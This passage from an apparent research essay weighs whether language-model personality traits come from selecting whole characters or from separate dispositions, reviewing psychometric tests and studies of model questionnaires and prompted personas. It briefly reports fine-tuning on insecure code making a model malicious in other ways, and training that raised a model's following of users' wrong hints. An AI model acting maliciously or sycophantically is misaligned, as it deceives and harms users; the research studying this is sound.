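Geng and colleagues provide a much larger comparison, although they tested a model's internal representations and not its scores. They used a public quiz in which volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. After filtering, they had average ratings for 2,000 characters, with a median of 26 ratings per character on each scale. They calculated the correlations across these characters for all 73,920 pairs of the 385 scales, then compared them with the similarity of the corresponding trait directions inside Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The two sets of figures correlated at .77, so traits that people see together in fictional characters tend to have similar directions in the model.

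The researchers built the trait directions by asking the model to act as named characters with extreme ratings on each scale, so some of this agreement could have come from the names. They repeated the analysis without names, using 220 scales for which both methods worked. The correlation was .64, down from .78 with names. None of 10,000 random rearrangements of the data produced a correlation that high, so the names account for only part of the agreement.

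This supports one premise of character selection, that models learn which traits belong together, but it is weaker evidence for selection itself. The volunteers' ratings show how audiences see fictional characters, not how often two traits appear together in the pre-training text. And "kind" and "gentle" have similar meanings, so a model could represent them similarly without treating them as parts of one character. A more demanding test would involve traits that go together for reasons unrelated to their meaning, such as using old bird names and saying the United States has 38 states.

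### The route to a character should not matter

Under strict selection, the character determines the average score for every trait. If a system prompt and fine-tuning lead a model to the same character, both should therefore produce the same spillover to its other traits.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes how different methods could have the same effect. It treats a model as having a degree of belief in each of several latent concepts. Examples in the prompt are evidence for one concept over another. Steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations, changes how probable each concept is before that evidence is considered. The researchers tested this theory on five ways a model's persona can change. It predicts that behaviour will switch suddenly once a prompt contains enough examples, and that steering will change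 how many examples this takes.

Training and steering would be interchangeable, as the insecure code case shows. One training example multiplied the odds in favour of the malicious Assistant by 25. Steering that multiplied the odds by 25 before training would give the malicious character the same share, so the averages for honesty and every other trait would also be the same.

The prediction applies only if both methods lead to the same character, and matching scores on the target trait don't establish that. In the library of four characters, a prompt that asks for blunt honesty might bring out the honest, cold character, while training on gentle but truthful answers might bring out the honest, warm one. Honesty would rise by 30 points in both cases, but warmth would fall by 20 points with the prompt and rise by 20 with the training. Hunter and colleagues found that spillover depends on the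 method and concluded that the persona selection model doesn't explain this. A defender of the model could reply that the methods selected different characters.

This reply could be used to excuse every failure, but a researcher can prevent that by choosing several traits in advance as a test of whether two versions of a model have the same character. If the versions match on all of those traits, strict selection predicts that they will also match on traits the researcher held back. A large difference on the held-back traits would count against the theory.

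### Scores from one conversation should agree more

In the strict model, a character lasts for a whole conversation, and the next conversation may have a different one. Honesty and warmth scores should therefore correlate more strongly when they come from the same conversation than when they come from different ones.

Suppose a study uses two prompts equally often, and the first produces the decent character 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. If the researcher measures honesty and warmth in every conversation, the two scores correlate at .85. If the researcher measures honesty in one conversation and warmth in a new conversation with the same prompt, they correlate at only .21. This remaining correlation comes from the prompt, which favours the same character both times. With a single prompt, the correlation between separate conversations would be zero.

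A model with stable dispositions of its own would not show this difference, because its traits would not change when a new conversation began. But the comparison is flawed, because in a single conversation the model's earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing, and its later answers may match them for that reason alone. A model that has just agreed with "I tell the truth" might then agree with "I am kind" only because its previous answer was also agreement.

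Shanahan and colleagues describe a conversation as one path through a tree of possible continuations, which a user with suitable software can go back and explore. A researcher could use this branching for a better test by letting a model hold a long opening conversation, making two copies of that conversation, and giving the honesty test in one and the warmth test in the other. Neither copy would contain the answers given in the other, but both sets of answers would follow from whatever character had emerged in the opening. If the scores correlated across many such openings, all with the same prompt, habits of answering could not be the reason. The opening would have to be long enough to settle the character, because Shanahan and colleagues argue that the range of characters a model might be enacting narrows only gradually.

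### Why correlations cannot distinguish characters from factors

A single continuous factor can reproduce every correlation in the two-character example. A model could have no separate characters, only a degree of decency that follows a normal distribution. If each standard deviation of decency adds 30 points to honesty, 20 to warmth and 10 to caution, and the noise is the same as before, the variances are again 1,000, 500 and 200, and the correlations are again .85, .67 and .63. The factor loadings are .95 for honesty, .89 for warmth and .71 for caution.

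Strict selection is an example of a latent profile model, in which an unobserved category determines the average of each score and the remaining variation is independent noise. When the scores are themselves categories, such as right or wrong answers, the equivalent is a latent class model. Bartholomew writes in *Old and New Approaches to Latent Variable Modelling* that Peter Molenaar and Alexander von Eye proved in *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994) that the match in the example holds generally. Every factor model has a latent profile model with the same covariances, and vice versa, so if one kind of model fits a set of correlations, the other kind can fit it too.

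This is because both models divide the covariances into a part that comes from the latent variable and separate noise in each score. K characters contribute up to K − 1 dimensions to the first part, and K − 1 factors can contribute the same dimensions. *Latent variable models and factor analysis*, by Bartholomew and Martin Knott, presents a general theory in which the two models differ only in whether the latent variable is categorical or continuous.

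A choice between a few characters can easily be mistaken for a continuous trait. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* considers how people might answer a questionnaire made up of gibberish. Some might give nearly the same answer throughout, and others might answer at random. The paper reports a simulation of 200 sets of answers to ten such questions, drawn from four groups with no natural order. The answers were highly consistent with one another and fitted a single-factor model perfectly, even though no continuous trait had produced them. A personality questionnaire that fits one factor could likewise be measuring four characters whose average scores happen to fall along a line.

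### What the full range of scores can add

Correlations discard most of the information in a set of scores. If the honesty scores came from the decent and crooked characters, the scores would cluster around 80 and 20, and about 2% would fall between 40 and 60. If they came from a continuous degree of decency, about 25% would fall in that range. A histogram of a few hundred honesty scores would show the difference.

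Caution would be far less useful because its two averages are only 20 points apart, and with this much noise the clusters merge into one hump. The two models would put 48% and 52% of caution scores between 40 and 60. In simulations that compared several kinds of model on normally distributed scores, 75 cases in each class were enough to identify the right model more than 95% of the time when the classes were far apart. Closer classes required 200 each. The simulated data met all of the models' assumptions, so real data will probably require more cases.

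Fitting a model to the full range of scores can also reveal a mismatch that the correlations don't show. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) found that if a single continuous factor produced the data, a model with two classes gets the variances right but underestimates the covariances. This happens because the usual method fits the whole distribution, and two clusters approximate a bell curve poorly. But the difference can be slight when each answer carries little information. Bartholomew describes fitting a model with two classes of candidate and a model with a continuous ability to five questions from an American law school admissions test, with almost indistinguishable results.

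Taxometrics is another approach. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* describes it as checking what each kind of latent variable implies for statistics such as covariances, and recommends using it alongside model fitting. In the two-character example, a researcher could group conversations by honesty and calculate the covariance between warmth and caution within each group. The covariance would be about zero where honesty is close to 80, because nearly every conversation there has the decent character, and about 200 where honesty is close to 50, because that group contains both characters. If decency were continuous, the covariance would be 20 at every level of honesty. The test is difficult if the two characters exist, because only about 23 of 1,000 conversations would have honesty scores between 40 and 60.

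A study that prompts a model to play ten heroes and ten villains will probably find two clusters of scores because the prompts specify two kinds of character. Clusters are more informative if they appear in repeated conversations under one prompt that leaves the character open. Smoothly spread scores would not rule out selection, since a model choosing among thousands of characters could produce scores at every level between honest and dishonest. Two or three classes can also fit a skewed but continuous trait better than one, so the number of classes in the best-fitting statistical model may not match the number of characters.

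## What would show that two traits are separate?

Two traits can be separate in three senses. They are statistically separate in a given population if knowing one score does not help predict the other. They are causally separate if something can change either trait while the other stays the same. They are representationally separate if different internal states of the network carry them. Traits in a model can be separate in any two of these senses but not the third.

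A model could have one internal state for honesty and another for warmth. If every prompt in a study raised both or lowered both, the two trait scores would be strongly correlated. But a researcher who changed only the honesty state would not change warmth. The traits would be separate causally and in the model's representations, but not statistically in that study.

Suppose that each extra point of honesty adds half a point of warmth, but the study's more honest prompts use stern wording, which removes half a point of warmth for each point of honesty gained. The two effects cancel, so the scores are uncorrelated. The model still has a state for each trait, but raising honesty without the stern wording would raise warmth, so the traits are not causally separate.

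A model might choose among four equally likely characters, one for each combination of honest or dishonest with warm or cold. Its honesty and warmth scores would be uncorrelated, and training it for honesty would leave its average warmth unchanged. Even so, the network might store the four characters as unrelated patterns of activation, with no state that represents honesty in general.

This last case is hard to detect. Lu and colleagues found directions for 240 traits by prompting models to show or suppress each trait, then subtracting one set of average activations from the other. If the four patterns were equally strong and perpendicular to each other, the same subtraction would produce perpendicular directions for honesty and warmth, so perpendicular directions don't prove that a network has a separate state for each trait.

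### Measuring each trait in more than one way

The classic test of statistical separateness comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They point out that any score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. For example, a judge who likes polite writing might give a polite model high marks for everything. To tell the two influences apart, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and calculates all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske then apply four criteria:

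1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The pattern of correlations between traits should be similar whichever methods the researcher uses.

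In an invented example from Campbell and Fiske, one trait's scores from two different methods correlate at .57. The trait correlates with a second trait at .51 when both are measured by the first method, but at only .22 when the second trait is measured by the other method. The difference is the effect of sharing a method. The trait narrowly meets the third criterion when measured by the first method, since .57 is higher than .51, but fails when measured by the second, because the two traits then correlate at .68. Campbell and Fiske think such failures are probably typical of research on individual differences.

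Traits are often harder to separate in real data. Campbell and Fiske describe a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, almost as high as the reliability of the ratings. The children also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Their classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at .12 with the test's honesty score and at .14 with its courtesy score. The raters may simply have thought well of some classmates and badly of others, so the .74 alone would not show that courteous children tend to be honest.

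For language models, a questionnaire and rated behaviour would be suitably different methods. Contreras calculated a matrix of this kind across 25 models, but compared the new questionnaire with the BFI-44, a standard personality questionnaire for people. Both rely on self-report, so any habit of answering that affects one could affect the other. With only 25 models, it is also hard to say that one correlation is higher than another, because a correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval from about .13 to .75. Marsh et al. extend Campbell and Fiske's approach with latent correlations, which allow for measurement error but can't make up for a shortage of models.

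Under character selection, the expected result depends on the library of characters. Suppose a questionnaire and a behavioural test score the same conversations, with independent noise and the same averages as in the example with one decent and one crooked character. The two measures of caution correlate at .50, but caution on the questionnaire correlates at .67 with honesty on the behavioural test, so caution fails the second criterion. Warmth also fails, because its two measures correlate at .80, which is lower than its correlation of .85 with honesty.

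With four equally likely characters, the two measures of honesty correlate at .90 and the two measures of warmth at .80, while honesty and warmth don't correlate. Both traits easily pass, even though the model is still only choosing characters. They also pass if the honest, warm character and the dishonest, cold one are each four times as common as either of the other two, because honesty and warmth then correlate at only .51. Separate dispositions also predict a pass, so a pass doesn't rule out selection from a varied library of characters. It does rule out a library in which the two traits nearly always go together.

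Failing the test is more informative than passing it, but a failure could also mean that the measures are poor or that the models differ too little. If every model in a study is extremely honest, the two measures of honesty will barely correlate. A pass applies only to the traits in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske note that social poise would probably be easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but a researcher should also check that it differs from leadership.

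### Differences between characters and changes within one

Suppose warm characters are generally more honest than cold ones, but any given character tells more white lies when it is trying to be especially kind. Honesty and warmth would then be positively correlated across characters and negatively correlated within each one. Both results would be correct, because the first compares different characters and the second compares the same character's behavior on different occasions.

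Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that psychologists often overlook this difference. A factor such as general intelligence describes how people differ from one another. The data behind it support the claim that a person less intelligent than Einstein would have scored lower than he did on an intelligence test, but they contain no information about how Einstein's own score would have changed if he had been less intelligent.

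The structure within individuals may also be completely different from the structure across people. Borsboom and colleagues report simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which each person had a different structure. For example, one person's scores followed a single factor and another's followed two. When the researchers analysed the whole group at one point in time, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, even if it was wrong for most people in the group.

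In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), Molenaar drew on such results to call for psychology to study individuals over time. His argument rests on ergodicity, the condition under which variation between individuals has the same structure as variation within a single individual over time. Ergodicity requires that every individual follow the same statistical model and that the model stay the same over time. According to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, Molenaar thought psychological data were extremely unlikely to meet these conditions.

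A factor found across 25 language models may not exist within any one of them. To learn how traits are related within a character, researchers have to hold that character fixed and test it repeatedly.

Strict selection predicts that no two scores will correlate in such a test, not even two measures of honesty. If the traits are instead separate dispositions that fluctuate independently, two measures of honesty from the same conversation should correlate, and so should two measures of warmth, but honesty should not correlate with warmth.

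Finding no correlations is ambiguous. Borsboom and colleagues call a trait "locally irrelevant" if it distinguishes people from one another but doesn't explain variation within any one person, as might be true of a very stable personality trait. A model with a perfectly stable disposition to be honest would show the same lack of correlation that strict selection predicts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to create some variation in honesty without changing the character, for instance by making lies more tempting in some conversations than in others.

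### Changing one trait, then the other

Borsboom and colleagues contrast intelligence with height. Platform shoes would make Einstein taller and let him reach a higher shelf, so it makes sense to say what extra height would do for him. Nobody knows how to adjust a person's intelligence in a similar way. Researchers can adjust a language model's traits with prompts, training or steering, so they can test directly whether two traits are causally separate.

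If honesty and warmth are separate dispositions, it should be possible to raise each without changing the other. Showing this in only one direction is not enough, because honesty could influence warmth without warmth influencing honesty. Warmth might also fail to rise only because it was already near the top of the scale. To guard against this when testing whether spillover was symmetrical, Hunter and colleagues left out near-zero effects on any trait for which more than half of the original scores were at most 5 or at least 95 out of 100.

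Training can make separate traits look connected. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in one of a model's possible outputs, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that output. If the output itself would still get the same score, the average level of the trait, T, changes by:

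ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are honest and warm, 40% are dishonest and cold, 10% are honest and cold, and 10% are dishonest and warm. A training step makes every honest answer 1.2 times as likely and every dishonest one 0.8 times as likely, whether or not the answer is warm. The share of honest answers rises from 50% to 60%, and the share of warm answers also rises, from 50% to 56%.

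This calculation is about individual answers rather than characters. Warmth rises because warm answers were more often honest, whatever the reason. In a simple simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs per prompt, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only output quality. An unrewarded trait became more common if it tended to accompany good quality and less common if it tended to accompany poor quality. It could not increase if no output showed it. The covariance also closely tracked changes in how often a small Qwen model followed a user's wrong hints in arithmetic, although the reward depended only on correct answers.

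Soubki and colleagues compare this with the long-tailed widowbird. A male's tail length correlates with other signs of fitness, so selection for fitness can also lengthen tails. But when a biologist cut some males' tails and glued the feathers onto others, the short-tailed males held their territories as long as the long-tailed ones. The traits could change together under selection and still be separable by direct intervention. Similarly, if training for honesty also raises warmth, researchers should try a more direct intervention before concluding that the traits are inseparable.

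If training only shifts probability between existing characters, a small step that favours each character in proportion to its honesty changes warmth in proportion to the covariance between the two traits. A small step that favours warmth in the same way changes honesty in proportion to the same covariance. Spillover should therefore occur in both directions, with the same sign, or in neither. If training for warmth raised honesty but training for honesty lowered warmth, this simple account of selection would be wrong. However, real training examples differ in more than one trait, so a defender of the account could say that the two training sets also favoured other things. Hunter and colleagues found that spillover was only partly symmetrical, and that the degree of symmetry depended on the training method.

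### Asking for every combination

Another test asks a model for every combination of two traits, including the unusual ones. The table shows the average honesty and warmth scores that two simple theories predict. In the second, the model has only a decent and a crooked character, and it plays each half of the time when the prompt asks for a mixture:

| Prompt asks for | Separate dispositions | Selection from two characters |
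|---|---|---|
| Honest and warm | 80 and 70 | 80 and 70 |
| Honest and cold | 80 and 30 | 50 and 50 |
| Dishonest and warm | 20 and 70 | 50 and 50 |
| Dishonest and cold | 20 and 30 | 20 and 30 |

The theories differ only in the two middle rows, so a study without mixed profiles can't distinguish between the theories. *Vibe Check* (2025) describes a prompting method that can set each of five personality traits independently to low, medium or high. That allows 243 profiles, but the study used only the three in which all traits were low, all were medium or all were high. This was reasonable for a study of how users respond to a chatbot's personality, but because the prompts always changed the traits together, the results provide no evidence that the model can separate them.

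Changing one trait at a time is better but can miss interactions between traits. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) changed five traits individually, along with two fixed combinations, and lists this approach as a limitation because it neglects links between traits. For example, an instruction to be honest might work well on a warm character and badly on a cold one. Only a design that tests every combination of the two traits would reveal this.

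Two linked dispositions might also produce the averages near 50 in the table when the instructions conflict. Scores from individual conversations would distinguish the two explanations. If the model is selecting a character, those scores should be close to either the decent or the crooked character's, with few in between.

Success is also ambiguous, because a model that can be honest and cold on request may have separate dispositions, or it may know a character who is both, such as the stern auditor. The rest of the prompt matters as well. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the traits a model expressed in dialogue depended on its assigned role and style as well as on the traits requested. Neuroticism, however, mostly followed the request. Researchers should therefore repeat each combination in several roles, or they could mistake the effect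 of a role for a link between two traits.

### Predicting behaviour once the character is known

If a trait is a separate disposition, its score should help predict new behaviour even when a researcher already knows which character the model is enacting. For example, an honesty score from one part of a conversation might predict whether the model will later admit to a mistake. Under strict selection, the score should add nothing if the character is known. Borsboom and colleagues call the general principle local independence, meaning that observed scores should no longer be related after an analysis accounts for the latent variable.

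Researchers can't observe the character directly. Suppose a model has only the decent and crooked characters, and a classifier identifies them correctly 90% of the time. Among conversations labelled decent, a tenth would have the crooked character, so two honesty scores from the same conversation would correlate at about .76 across all the conversations with that label. Honesty would appear to predict new behaviour independently of the character, but only because the honesty scores help distinguish the mislabelled conversations from the rest.

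Measuring many other traits would identify the character more accurately. If an honesty score still improved predictions after that, it would be evidence against strict selection from a small library. A larger library, however, might contain two characters who differ only in honesty, and the score would then help to tell them apart.

Taxometric methods address the related question of whether there are distinct characters at all. The psychologist Paul Meehl developed them to find out whether conditions such as a liability to schizophrenia mark a distinct kind of person or one end of a continuum. Correlations can't answer this because, as Borsboom and colleagues point out, a model with six types of people would fit the same covariances as a model with five continuous personality factors.

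Meehl looked for agreement between different procedures rather than relying on a single result, such as a peak in the covariance between two traits at middling levels of a third. If the kinds are real, the procedures should give similar estimates of how common each one is. In the example with two equally likely characters, the estimate for each character should be about half whether the conversations are sorted by honesty, warmth or caution.

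But evidence of distinct kinds would not settle whether traits are separate, because each trait could have its own kinds. A model could have one switch for honesty and another for warmth, each on or off regardless of the other. If the model were instead choosing from a small library of characters, the kinds would also have to coincide, with mostly the same conversations in the honest group as in the warm group.

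### Does character selection rule anything out?

The library of four characters could pass nearly all of these tests for separate traits. This points to the main objection to character selection, that any result can be attributed to some character. If a model is kind but deceitful, a defender can say that the library contained a kind deceiver. The vagueness of the word "persona" makes this easier. In the online discussion *What is a good mathematical framing for 'personas'?*, one participant would count the combined editors of a Wikipedia page as a persona, but hesitates over an automated weather station.

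In one of the main examples in the post by Marks and colleagues, training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in other ways. A commenter objected that the theory could have explained the model staying harmless just as well, because most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples looked deliberate. In about a sixth of them, the code gave every user full access to a file although nobody had asked for this. The author added that the theory predicts more malicious behaviour than in the original model, not that most of the trained model's behaviour will be malicious.

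The author is right about the direction of the change if malicious characters are more likely than the others to produce the training examples. But the commenter is right that its size depends on the mix of careless and malicious characters in the library, and without those numbers the theory is compatible with either a tiny effect or a very large one. In another of the post's examples, old bird names led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century. The commenter accepted that this result was harder to explain away. The theory would predict the opposite result only if a large group of modern people used old bird names for fun.

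To make the theory testable, before seeing the results researchers could choose a set of profiles, estimate how common each one is in the pre-training text, and predict how much training the model will need to adopt it. Another commenter suggested measuring the amount of training in bits of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis.

Suppose the honest, warm character makes up 40% of the library and the honest, cold one makes up 10%. Raising the first to 90% takes about 3.8 bits of evidence, and raising the second to 90% takes about 6.3. If each training example provides the same amount of evidence, the rarer character needs about 1.7 times as many examples. A simple theory of separate dispositions predicts that both need the same number, because half of the library's characters are warm and half are cold, so warmth has as far to rise as to fall. The two theories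 therefore predict different amounts of training, even if the model can eventually reach both profiles.

Researchers could also train a model on documents about characters they had made up. A third commenter on the post imagined documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach. If later training only makes the model like the beach, it should also become more likely to say that it likes football. The researchers could then add documents about Sam, who likes the beach too but prefers basketball and Dutch art, and vary how many documents describe each character. Because they would know the characters in advance, they couldn't invent one afterwards to fit the results. Each character's tastes also have no obvious connection in meaning, which makes other explanations less likely.

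This reply answers much but not all of the objection. The number of documents about a character is only a rough guide to how readily a model will play that character, and training probably doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. A combination of traits can also seem common or rare depending on how finely researchers describe it. The researchers would need to calibrate the method on some profiles, then test it on others.

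A defender could also say that the model portrayed its character badly. Marks and colleagues compare a model's strange mistakes to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Neither would contradict their theory, but a line that served some purpose other than portraying the character would. A fair test should therefore use only behaviour that the model is clearly capable of, such as stating a fact it already knows. With these restrictions, character selection rules out some results. The claim that some character could explain a result shouldn't count as evidence for the theory, because it could be made about any result.

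### Characters are described by traits

Character selection and separate traits may be partly compatible theories, because we usually describe a character by listing its traits. If a library of characters contained every combination of honesty, warmth and caution, each as common as it would be if the traits were unrelated, then choosing a character would amount to setting each trait independently. The two theories would then predict the same correlations and the same effects of training, though they could still differ on how the network stores the traits.

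At the other extreme, if the library contains only the decent and crooked characters, honesty can't change without warmth. Most cases should fall in between. We can measure how closely the two traits are tied by how much learning whether a character is honest reduces uncertainty about whether it is warm. With only the decent and crooked characters, it removes all the uncertainty, which is one bit. It removes about 0.28 bits when the two mixed characters each have a 10% share, and nothing when all four are equally common. Separability in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on the library as well as the traits.

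Characters also have knowledge, beliefs and ways of speaking that a list of traits leaves out. The model trained on old bird names said that the United States had 38 states, as someone from the 19th century might have, without becoming more or less honest. A theory about which characters use those names could have predicted that answer, but scores for honesty, warmth and caution could not.

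## How do trait scores correlate across models and prompted characters?

How strongly honesty and warmth are linked depends on a model's library of characters, which nobody can list directly. Researchers can only score many models, or one model playing many characters, and see which traits vary together. Models from different companies have had different training, so a correlation across them may reflect which behaviours developers tend to train together. Prompted characters share one network, but the correlations across them depend partly on which prompts the researcher chooses.

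### Five factors across 25 models

Contreras wanted a questionnaire that didn't borrow its traits from human psychology. Starting from 12 kinds of behaviour that vary between chat models, such as flattery, hedging and over-refusal, Contreras wrote 300 items and put each one to 25 models 30 times. In 240 of them the model rated its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses. A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, and 100 statements fitted one of them clearly enough to keep:

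| Factor | What a high scorer claims to do | Share of variance | Correlation with human ratings of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user and speak up about problems | 8.0% | .18 |
| Deference | Stay within the request and withhold judgement | 7.8% | −.10 |
| Guardedness | Refuse doubtful requests and keep an impersonal tone | 5.5% | −.14 |
| Boldness | Take creative risks and offer opinions | 5.0% | .10 |
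| Verbosity | Add background, disclaimers and offers of help | 4.9% | .40 |

Responsiveness comes closest to a general factor, because its statements come from 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour. A high-scoring model denies both agreeing with users just to please them and staying impersonal when a user is casual, so the factor combines statements about honesty with statements about warmth. Contreras connects Responsiveness with the helpful assistant that developers aim for in post-training. This fits the character-selection view, since models might differ mainly in how fully they enact a standard Assistant.

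But responsiveness accounts for hardly more variance than deference does, and all five factors together account for only 31%. The analysis rotated the factors, which tends to spread out variance that a single general factor would have captured, so the 8% may be an underestimate. Under strict selection, five factors require at least six characters. Twenty-five models could easily supply that many, so the number of factors rules out only a library of fewer than six characters.

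Among the fitted factors, guardedness was nearly uncorrelated with the rest, which makes it look like the best candidate for a separate trait. But when Contreras averaged each model's answers into scores, which are what a developer would see, guardedness correlated with deference at −.64.

Small overlaps can add up to a gap this large. For example, two uncorrelated factors might each have many statements that load .5 on their own factor and −.2 on the other, within the .3 limit that Contreras allowed. Averaging each factor's statements removes most of the noise but keeps the overlap, because the overlap has the same sign in every statement. The two average scores would then correlate at −.20/.29, or about −.69. Whether guardedness counts as separate in this population therefore depends on whether one means the factor or the score.

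The guardedness factor also mixes caution with an impersonal manner. It includes statements about refusing risky requests and one about being functional rather than personable. Models whose self-descriptions are more cautious also tend to have less personable ones. This could be because the models are playing a reserved, official sort of character, or because companies trained them for both traits.

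### What 25 averages can hide

Contreras found almost the same factors in the first 15 runs as in the last 15, with a similarity of at least .957 out of 1 between matching factors. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so this is no evidence that a new set of models would have the same factors. Without OpenAI's four models, the similarity for verbosity fell to .61. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors suggested 19, most of them small and hard to interpret, and Contreras chose five after comparing several solutions. The five-factor model fitted the held-out runs badly, scoring at best .65 on a fit index, while the study's original plan had required more than .90.

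Models from one developer share data and methods, and developers copy one another. A company that rewards caution might also reward formality, and the two traits would then correlate across models even if nothing inside any network linked them. Neither reading of trait scores predicts which traits companies will reward together, so correlations across models are a weak test of both.

The design also removes most of the evidence about characters. Contreras put every item to the model in a new conversation and averaged the 30 answers. A model that always answers 3 gets the same average as one that plays a bold character half the time, answering 5, and a timid one the other half, answering 1. The averages can therefore be very stable across runs even if the character keeps changing between conversations.

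The information lost in averaging can't be recovered from the individual answers, because a model's seventh answers to two items came from different conversations and may not involve the same character. Contreras calculated the internal consistency of each model's answers by treating its 30 runs as 30 people, and the values were scattered around zero for nearly every model. We would expect this result under either strict selection or perfectly stable separate dispositions.

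### Self-description and behaviour

The models that call themselves guarded aren't the ones that people find guarded. The five correlations in the table average .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. If one character determined everything a model does, including how it fills in a questionnaire, the two sets of ratings should agree. Even if the model's character accounted for only a quarter of the variance in each measure, the correlation would be .25.

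The models did differ in ways that observers could see, since human raters and a panel of three language models agreed about their behaviour at an average correlation of .51. Of the five traits, guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, yet self-reported guardedness correlated with them at −.14. Self-reported verbosity was a partial exception, correlating with human ratings at .40, but it correlated at only .12 with how many words the models wrote. Scores from the questionnaire's statements and from its described situations correlated at −.07, even though both covered the same 12 kinds of behaviour.

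This is a problem for the idea that a single character lies behind every measure. A character, as Marks and colleagues use the term, has beliefs as well as traits, presumably including beliefs about itself. The result is easier to explain if the dispositions are separate. A model could have a disposition to refuse doubtful requests that is unconnected to what it writes about refusing, and the questionnaire would simply be a bad measure of that disposition.

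A defender of character selection has two replies. First, developers may train self-description separately from behaviour, so that every model describes the same careful, helpful assistant however it acts. Contreras suggests a mechanism of this kind, and it would explain why self-ratings don't match behaviour for caution, which developers care about a great deal, but match somewhat for verbosity. Second, the survey format may bring out a different character, since the questionnaire asked for a single number in computer-readable form, while the behavioural test used casual messages about boiled steak and litter boxes.

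Both replies are plausible and let a defender keep the theory, but they take away most of the questionnaire evidence for it. If self-description is trained separately, then at least one part of the character can change while the rest stays the same. If a model plays a different character in a survey than in an ordinary chat, then questionnaires can't show which character users will meet.

The measured gap could also be larger than the true one. The behavioural test had only 20 prompts, and people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses. On the four prompts that Contreras chose to elicit caution, the correlation for guardedness rose to .35, though each model had only a handful of ratings on those prompts. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

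### One model playing many characters

Researchers who want more than 25 cases usually create them by varying the prompt. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues established the usual method in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023, published in a journal in 2025). They tested 18 models, all now long out of date. They gave each model 1,250 versions of the prompt, combining 50 short self-descriptions with different instructions and answer scales. The self-descriptions were deliberately ordinary, with lines about remodelling homes or liking Halloween. They counted each version as one respondent and gave it two personality questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44.

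Both questionnaires measure the Big Five traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. To pass the test of discriminant validity, a trait's score on the long questionnaire had to correlate more strongly with the same trait on the short one than with the other four traits. The average difference had to be at least .40.

Averaging correlations can hide a failure to separate two traits. Suppose extraversion correlates at .90 across the two questionnaires, and at .85, .30, .20 and .15 with the other four traits. Those four correlations average .375, so extraversion passes comfortably with a difference of .525, even though it would be almost indistinguishable from the trait it correlates with at .85. Campbell and Fiske's criteria would reveal this because they compare the correlations one at a time.

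Serapio-García and colleagues found that scores were reliable and valid for some models under some prompts, and that larger models with instruction training did better. In the models that passed, the traits did not all follow a single dimension across the 1,250 respondents. This counts against the scores reflecting a choice between two characters, but not against a choice among the 50 that the prompts supplied.

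They then set traits deliberately, using lists of adjectives at nine levels of intensity, first for one trait at a time and then for several at once. Setting several at once is more useful here because it allows unusual mixtures. They concluded that prompts could shape a model's output to mimic specific personality profiles. As with the stern auditor, success may mean that the model can adjust each trait separately or that it has learned a character who fits the requested profile.

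### Stricter tests with simulated users

A user simulator is a language model that plays a particular person, usually to test an assistant. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked whether these simulated people behave as they describe themselves. Each one rated itself on 18 statements, chose what to do in 30 situations, and answered 18 open questions, and another model scored the open answers. All three methods covered the same six narrow traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and emotional volatility.

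This design allows a proper version of Campbell and Fiske's test. The researchers applied the first three of its four criteria, which together require two measures of the same trait to agree more closely than measures of different traits do. They used 75 well-known people and fictional characters, and two sets of 100 simulated users, each based on a real conversation with a chatbot. For the well-known figures, 68% of tests met all three criteria, compared with 75% and 63% for the two sets of simulated users.

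Most of the failures were in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three sets. Among the well-known figures, creative imagination met the second criterion in only 33% of its tests and the third in 18%. Intellectual curiosity was also weak in the sets based on chats. Curiosity and imagination are both part of openness in the Big Five, so some overlap would not be surprising in people either. Without human results for the same questions, it's hard to say whether 68% is low.

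The perfect record for respectfulness and volatility is evidence against a choice between only pleasant and unpleasant characters, because the rude characters would then also have been volatile. The record is still consistent with selection from a varied set of characters, which the researchers supplied by prompting for 75 different people.

Zhang and colleagues also found much closer agreement between self-description and behaviour than Contreras did. Across the 75 well-known figures, self-ratings correlated at an average of .80 with choices in the described situations and .71 with the scored answers, compared with Contreras's .09. This seems to support character selection, since self-description and behaviour change together when a prompt actually changes the character.

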